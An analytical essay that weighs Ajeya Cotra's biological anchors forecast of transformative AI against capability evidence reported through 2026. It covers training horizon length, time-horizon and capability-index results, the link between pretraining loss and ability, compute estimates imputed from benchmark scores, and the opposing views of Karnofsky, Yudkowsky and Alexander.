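Before the autumn of 2024, post-training used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, so the effective horizon was barely more than one second. If a developer now splits training compute evenly between the two, the horizon rises only to two seconds. The length of the post-training tasks barely matters, because pretraining still supplies almost all the data points. To reach 32 seconds, the median of Cotra's short-horizon range, a developer would have to use about 97% of training compute on long tasks.

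The individual tasks are already long by her measure. At five tokens per subjective second, writing 20,000 tokens before receiving a reward takes a model more than a subjective hour, which falls in her medium range. But by her averaging rule, training as a whole is still at the bottom of the short range.

A critic could object to the averaging, since Cotra herself wasn't sure it makes sense to divide a model's training among separate skills. Her report describes a view on which a transformative model would need a substantial share of its data, perhaps 1% or 10%, to come from very long tasks. If 1% of the data points lasted an hour each, those tasks would take up 97% of the training time. On that view, current models have a low average because developers have barely begun training them on very long tasks.

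But current models also do tasks much longer than any they are likely to have trained on. Redwood Research expects that developers generally can't afford reinforcement learning on tasks as large as the biggest projects people now give to agents. If so, months of useful work on a software project must come from skills learned on shorter tasks, combined with frequent testing during the project. These are two of the shortcuts that Cotra thought might reduce the horizon.

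### The case for higher ranges

The strongest results all come from work that a program can check. Developers find reinforcement learning harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

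Epoch AI found a similar weakness in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research and publishing. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two score almost the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

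OpenAI's internal results support the same conclusion. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. A 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of roughly two to four hours, about one-twentieth to one-tenth of the work-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

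Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is even larger at 80% reliability. He used benchmark scores to extrapolate METR's trend, which gave the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his estimate for real work from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared the same models on both measures, the gaps fell to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

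Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete, an objection that Naam also discusses. Suppose that 15% of a company's requests are impossible, for example because they lack necessary information. A model would then have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does, its 80% horizon would shrink more than fivefold, while its 50% horizon would shrink by only a third. Redwood's March estimate of the gap was also much smaller, with horizons on random tasks inside AI companies only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

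Even the smaller gaps matter for Cotra's hypotheses, because a transformative model has to do the work that companies need, whether or not a program can check it. METR also cautions that it compares models with people who are new to a project, such as freelancers, which leaves out what an experienced employee has learned over months. Cotra thought that quick learning of this kind was the main reason a transformative model might need a long training horizon, but METR's tasks barely test it. A model that debugs an unfamiliar program for several hours has to learn how the program behaves, but that is much less than mastering a new profession. Redwood Research also found that agents weren't very good at using advice.

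AI is nevertheless starting to speed up research, one of the two routes to TAI that Cotra described. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she concludes from a METR investigation that AI has probably already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, though she had not seen the unredacted version. In 2020, she thought a model that transformed the economy through research would have to speed up the relevant fields much more than tenfold.

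### The six hypotheses in turn

The evidence on the lifetime hypothesis is mixed. Cotra thought it could prove true if a much smaller model than she expected were enough, or if a model learned almost as efficiently as a child. The first looks more plausible now that models well below the size of a human brain do skilled work. The second looks less plausible because models are trained on far more text than before. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes of text, and by the same conversion Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained on about 5,000. Models have become more capable without learning more like children, so if TAI arrives with as little compute as this hypothesis predicts, childlike learning will probably not be the reason.

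Recent capabilities favor the short horizon hypothesis the most. It fits the success of models trained mainly to predict text, with relatively few long tasks added. Cotra thought methods for shortening the horizon to a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020, but by her averaging rule, developers may already be training with a horizon of a few seconds. However, this evidence only shows that short-horizon training can produce models that program well. It would be much stronger if the same training also produced good judgment in work that is hard to check.

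Cotra gives two readings of the genome hypothesis. The literal reading calls for a compact network, and the published designs of leading models are nothing like one, which counts against that reading. On the looser reading, an ordinary network needs a limited core of long-horizon training, about 7.5e8 data points. Current methods broadly resemble this, but the tasks are far too short. If half of Grok 4's compute had gone to tasks lasting a subjective year, it would have covered at most a few hundred thousand of them, thousands of times fewer than the hypothesis requires. Recent capabilities therefore provide little evidence about the looser reading, though the lack of evidence for quick learning still counts mildly against it.

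The medium horizon hypothesis remains the main alternative to short horizon. It assumes that the important skills need feedback over hours or days, and models are weakest where feedback takes that long. Naam's comparison and Epoch AI's test both support it, although neither was about Cotra's ranges. Another explanation, suggested by Redwood, is that good judgment comes mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, a larger model trained in the usual way might close the gap, as the short horizon hypothesis predicts. The evidence does not yet show which explanation is right, so it should lower the weight on medium horizon less than the weight on the hypotheses above it.

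Recent results weaken the long horizon hypothesis more clearly. Alexander doubts that TAI needs a horizon of years, because people can split most projects into shorter tasks and many employees stay in a job for less than a year. Cotra makes a similar point about software. Once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them might make steady progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. The month-long software projects show that the approach already works in favorable cases. The remaining case for long horizons rests mostly on her original argument that evolution needed whole lifetimes to select for fast learners, which tests of current models have not refuted.

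The evolution hypothesis has the least support. Cotra's comparison of AlphaStar with the first jellyfish-like animals applies even more strongly to recent models. Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much compute as AlphaStar, which equals only 50 seconds of evolution at Cotra's estimated rate of 1e25 FLOP per second, yet it could do programming tasks that take a skilled person almost two hours. Cotra also thought that a compute requirement as high as this hypothesis implies might mean that gradient descent gets stuck before it finds a transformative model. Language models have kept improving with the same basic method, so there is no sign of such a barrier in programming, though one could still appear in skills that developers have not yet managed to train.

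## Can capability at a given compute test the hypotheses?

Capability at a given compute tests the hypotheses only weakly. Each of Cotra's hypotheses gives a probability distribution for the least compute that would be enough for TAI, but doesn't specify what abilities a model should have with a tenth or a millionth of that compute. Anyone who takes a skilled programming model as a sign of a low requirement is therefore adding an assumption about how abilities build up on the way to TAI.

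### The missing capability curve

Suppose that developers keep using the methods of 2020, so that no adjustment for better algorithms is needed. Suppose also that a score measures how much of the economy's work a model can do, with 0 for a model trained on 1e23 FLOP and 100 for TAI. Here are two invented curves:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score on curve A | Score on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | 0 | 0 |
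| 1e25 | 20 | 20 |
| 5e26 | 37 | 37 |
| 1e28 | 100 (TAI) | 48 |
| 1e31 | | 74 |
| 1e34 | | 100 (TAI) |

Up to 5e26 FLOP, about the compute of Grok 4, both curves rise by 10 points per order of magnitude. Curve A then steepens to 48 points per order of magnitude and reaches TAI at the lifetime median. Curve B slows to 9 points and reaches TAI with six orders of magnitude more compute than curve A, close to the medium horizon median. A developer who had measured every model up to Grok 4's compute would have the same data under either curve.

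Whether a curve is straight depends on the scale, so curve B is not more plausible for being nearly straight. If every point above 37 counted for about a fifth as much, TAI would be at 50 instead of 100. Curve A would then be straight, and curve B would flatten to less than 2 points per order of magnitude. The models would be the same, and no measurement of models trained with less than 5e26 FLOP could show which scale is right.

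The same gap appears when a reader tries to update the weights. To do this, the reader multiplies the ratio of two hypotheses' weights by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under them. Cotra's weights for short and medium horizon are 20% and 30%. Suppose a model trained with 5e26 FLOP can do two-hour programming tasks. Two readers can accept every number in Cotra's report and still update differently on this observation. One who thinks it was three times as likely under short horizon ends up favoring short horizon by two to one. Another, who thinks it was equally likely under both because programming comes early on any path to TAI, still favors medium horizon by three to two.

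The report implies a probability for one observation, the arrival of TAI, so TAI's absence changes the weights by a calculable amount. For lesser abilities, Cotra offered only looser remarks, such as her comparison with bees and mice and her list of jobs for short-horizon models. Tom Davidson's later model adds part of a curve relating capability to compute, with six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and all of them. But that gap is a guess, and none of the six hypotheses implies it.

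### How loss and capability come apart

Models with similar compute can differ a lot in ability, so even if each hypothesis came with a curve, real models would not all lie on it. The clearest evidence comes from figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 comparing pretraining loss with scores on a capability index.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to the fourth. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 if the model gives "chocolate" a 50% chance and 2.3 if it gives 10%. Averaging these losses over a long text gives the model's loss, also called log-perplexity.

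*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 on that sample, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40.5%. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, which corresponds to a probability of about 41.6%.

Such small differences can matter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. On this view, loss measures the source of a model's abilities. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

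The capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, traces it to the study that put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its usual form, a model with capability C taking a benchmark of difficulty D has:

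**Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))**

The constant a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 by definition, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Whether a step from 130 to 140 is as large as one from 170 to 180 depends on the assumed shape of the equation.

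Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but they agree closely for OpenAI's first reasoning models. o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version and 142.7 on Epoch AI's, and o3 scores 149 and 147.1. The results below therefore don't seem to come only from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

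机器之心 lists the values from the charts that Jared Kaplan published on December 4, 2026 (losses are comparable only within one company):

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
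| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Unreleased Claude model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the same figures for OpenAI's models and rounds those for the Sonnets.

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. Across the three Sonnets, it rose by 10.5 points with no change in loss. Epoch AI found that the best models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. At that rate, the rise from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken almost four years instead of 11 months. Lorica attributes much of that rise to reinforcement learning.

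A model can have a lower loss than another and still be less capable. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 and probably used more compute, but it scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's data show that its unreleased model of August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly lower.

Outsiders don't know how much compute each model's post-training used, so equal loss doesn't prove equal compute. Some of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 surely came from extra FLOP. But post-training started at about 1% of pretraining compute, so it could grow many times over and raise the total only modestly. GPT-4.5 used perhaps five times GPT-4o's compute and gained 10 points, while o1 gained 15.5 points with the same loss as GPT-4o.

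The relationship also changed over time. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. According to 机器之心, they found no speed-up of that size in the capability index, so a given drop in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in ability. Part of the change in slope may be measurement error, because OpenAI's sample of code is small and GPT-4o split text into tokens differently from GPT-4.

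The timing of capability gains also seems to depend on when each company adopted a method. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observed in late 2026 that the index's growth rate roughly doubled once for OpenAI's models, in 2024, and once for Anthropic's, in late 2025. Each company may have sped up when it started large-scale reasoning training. If so, two companies with equal compute in early 2025 could have had models of quite different ability for reasons unrelated to compute.

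Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, and the same is true of training compute. When a model completes a task, its compute was evidently enough with the methods of the day. A model that fails might still have succeeded with the same compute and better post-training, as o3 did on problems GPT-4o had failed. Scores can therefore show that an ability takes less compute than people thought, but not that it takes a lot.

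### Inference compute and teams of agents

A model's score also depends on how much compute it uses during the test. A model with 2e12 parameters, a plausible size for the largest runs of 2025, uses about 4e12 FLOP for each token it writes. A short answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 2e15 FLOP. If 100 copies each write a million tokens on the same problem, they use 4e20 FLOP, 200,000 times as much. The training compute is the same in both cases, but the results may be very different.

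Test scores also depend on the "harness", the program that runs a model as an agent. Raschka writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it. Training compute figures cover only the first two. 机器之心 notes that in Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration. This may explain part of the 3-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 (179.4) and GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4).

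This confound could bias a test of Cotra's hypotheses in either direction. Her virtual worker has to do a job about as cheaply and quickly as a person, so a model that needs a hundred copies and a large bill to match one employee is further from TAI than its best score suggests. But a team of small models might transform the economy with less training compute than any single model would need. Together, about 500 copies of the model above perform 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, the same as the single network in Cotra's central case. Her formula doesn't establish whether 500 cooperating copies are worth as much as one network 500 times the size.

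Benchmarks add another error because models do better on them than on ordinary work. Benchmarks can also agree with each other because they test similar tasks. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and it cites a 40% speed-up in METR's task time horizons that October. Both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, for which reinforcement learning works best, so progress on both could have sped up even if progress on other kinds of work had not.

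### Compute figures that come from scores

Compute estimates imputed from benchmark scores can't be used to test the hypotheses, and they are common among the leading models. In Epoch AI's list of 33 large models, seven have estimates of this kind, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Benchmark scores also contributed to the estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2. GPT-4.1 has no compute estimate, and Epoch AI included it partly because it outperformed GPT-4.5.

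On a chart of capability against compute, a model whose compute was imputed lies close to the trend by construction. This makes the relationship look tighter than it is and hides the exceptions. If GPT-4.5 used about 2e26 FLOP instead of the imputed 6.4e25, the most informative fact about it is that three times as much compute produced no extra performance, and the imputed figure removes that fact from the data.

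A test could use only models whose compute figures are based on chips, cost, or parameters and training data, such as GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. That would leave few of the most capable models and almost none with reasoning training.

Adjusting for algorithmic progress makes the test circular in a subtler way, because 2020-equivalent compute is defined by performance. If o3 beats GPT-4o with about the same physical FLOP, the adjustment counts the difference as algorithmic progress and raises o3's 2020-equivalent compute to match its performance. No result could then contradict the claim that capability depends on 2020-equivalent compute.

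The comparison with Cotra's ranges applies one average rate to all models, which avoids this for any single model. But the average still comes from the same kind of measurement, so it can place models on a common scale without showing that moving up the scale leads to TAI.

### What the framework can bear

Defenders and critics of the report disagree about how much it was meant to show. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive at the time, makes the most modest claims for it in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, and he grants most of the criticisms. The report treats TAI as the product of one enormous trial-and-error run, which he thinks is unlikely. He expects several narrower systems to spread through the economy and improve until some combination can automate enough science. The report also treats compute as the only major obstacle, although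 suitable training data and environments might be harder to obtain.

Karnofsky still thinks the framework is useful for setting limits on reasonable forecasts:

| TAI by | His probability | The range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two thirds | One third to 90% |

The reasoning is that by 2060, companies should be able to afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks where a single attempt takes a huge amount of computation. Compute would then be so plentiful that anyone who still expected no TAI would have to point to an obstacle other than compute, and researchers would have had 40 years to remove it.

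Most of the problems above don't affect this argument, because it needs only the upper end of Cotra's ranges and no curve of partial abilities. The limit on early dates is weaker. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of TAI by 2036 above 50%, partly because he doubted that enough compute for long-horizon training would be available by then. Forecasters who now expect TAI in the early 2030s give earlier dates than that limit allows. If they are right, the framework will have failed to bound how early TAI could arrive, which is the bound people most needed. Capability data can't settle this in the meantime, because a 50% chance by 2060 is compatible with almost anything a model can do in 2026.

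Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects even the modest version. He thinks brains and AIs use computation so differently that the amount in a brain has no useful connection to the amount needed to train an AI. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the report on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this kind of objection with a Victorian scientist who wonders when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, measures its diameter and predicts that a ship will do the same once it is as wide as the moon. He could even extrapolate a date from the steady growth of ships since the first kayaks.

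The analogy is unfair in one respect. Adding compute makes a neural network better at prediction, and usually at other things too, whereas widening a ship doesn't help it get into space. Cotra therefore extrapolated a quantity that affects capability. But this answers only part of the objection, because the fact that more compute helps is no reason to think that TAI will arrive near the compute of a brain.

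Rough estimates can work well if each input is nearly right. Multiplying five inputs that are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, typically gives a result that is off by less than a factor of five. Cotra's horizon length alone ranges over nine orders of magnitude, so the errors in her inputs don't cancel in this way.

A weakness of Yudkowsky's position is that it implies no curve either. If people can learn nothing from brain computation, then a capable model at 5e26 FLOP is no more evidence for him than for Cotra. He did expect earlier dates. Alexander mentions that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. An early arrival would confirm that expectation, but it would be equally consistent with a low anchor and with no anchor.

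One argument for the framework is that its separate methods give similar dates. Alexander observed in 2022 that four of the six hypotheses gave dates within 20 years of 2050, close to the median on the forecasting site Metaculus and not far from a survey of 352 AI experts. When he changed the weights and several growth assumptions at once, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. His unease about this agreement was justified, because when affordable compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a thousandfold difference in the requirement shifts the date by little more than five years. Similar dates are therefore no evidence that any of the requirements is right.

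By 2026, Alexander had become more favorable. On Astral Codex Ten, he argues that Cotra bet that progress would be smooth and measurable, and was mostly right. Researchers could express improvements as multiples of compute rather than as unrelated breakthroughs. He also finds that the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go.

Alexander is right that progress has been fairly regular. In Epoch AI's data, the best score on the index rose along a straight line of 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared. Long stagnation and sudden leaps would have been much worse for Cotra's method. But part of the smoothness comes from the definition of effective compute, which includes any gain that physical compute can't explain. The loss data, published after Alexander wrote, also show large gains that owed little to pretraining. And both invented curves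 are perfectly smooth up to 5e26 FLOP, so we can't tell from smooth progress so far how much distance remains. His sense that the anchors fit that distance is a personal impression of how close AI feels, and he allows that the report's success may have been luck.

Karnofsky's reading is the easiest of the three to defend, but only for late dates. Yudkowsky is right that nobody has established a link between the brain and the training compute requirement. Even so, compute turned out to be a useful measure of progress, as Alexander argues.

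### What a fair test would need

A better test would start with predictions written down before the results are known. Mowshowitz reports that after OpenAI published its models' losses, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. For Cotra's hypotheses, the predictions would have to be probabilities. A defender of the short horizon hypothesis might give a 60% chance that a model trained with 1e27 FLOP can run a small company's accounts for a month without help, and a defender of medium horizon might give 20%. Success would then triple the odds of short horizon relative to medium horizon, and failure would halve them.

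The models would also have to differ only in compute. Companies change their methods with almost every release, so a series such as GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 mixes the effects of scale and technique. A developer could instead train four models with the same recipe at 1e23, 1e24, 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP, with the same split between pretraining and post-training and the same inference budget for each. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, the final runs would cost about $150 million, which a large company could afford. The largest run would still be two orders of magnitude below the lifetime median. The series could show how capability changes with compute up to 1e26 FLOP, but it could distinguish between the hypotheses only if each had already predicted a different curve over that range.

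Compute figures would have to come from the developers' records. Raschka asked for OpenAI's loss chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates, which would have supplied much of what is missing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute, and describes plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. A test needs separate figures for each model's pretraining, post-training and synthetic data, so company-wide allocation figures are not enough.

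Loss can't replace those figures, especially if it becomes the basis for a limit on development. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls toward the end of a run. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this.

Effective horizon length also needs measuring, since it accounts for most of the distance between three of the hypotheses. If developers published how many rewarded attempts a model made and how long each one took, outsiders could calculate its average horizon. Researchers could also test Cotra's formula directly, without waiting for TAI, by training the same network on versions of a task whose consequences take one, ten or a hundred subjective minutes to appear. The formula implies that each tenfold increase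 in the horizon needs ten times as much compute. If each increase only doubled the compute, and the pattern continued, a horizon 1,000 times longer (the difference between the short and medium ranges) would need about eight times as much compute instead of 1,000 times.
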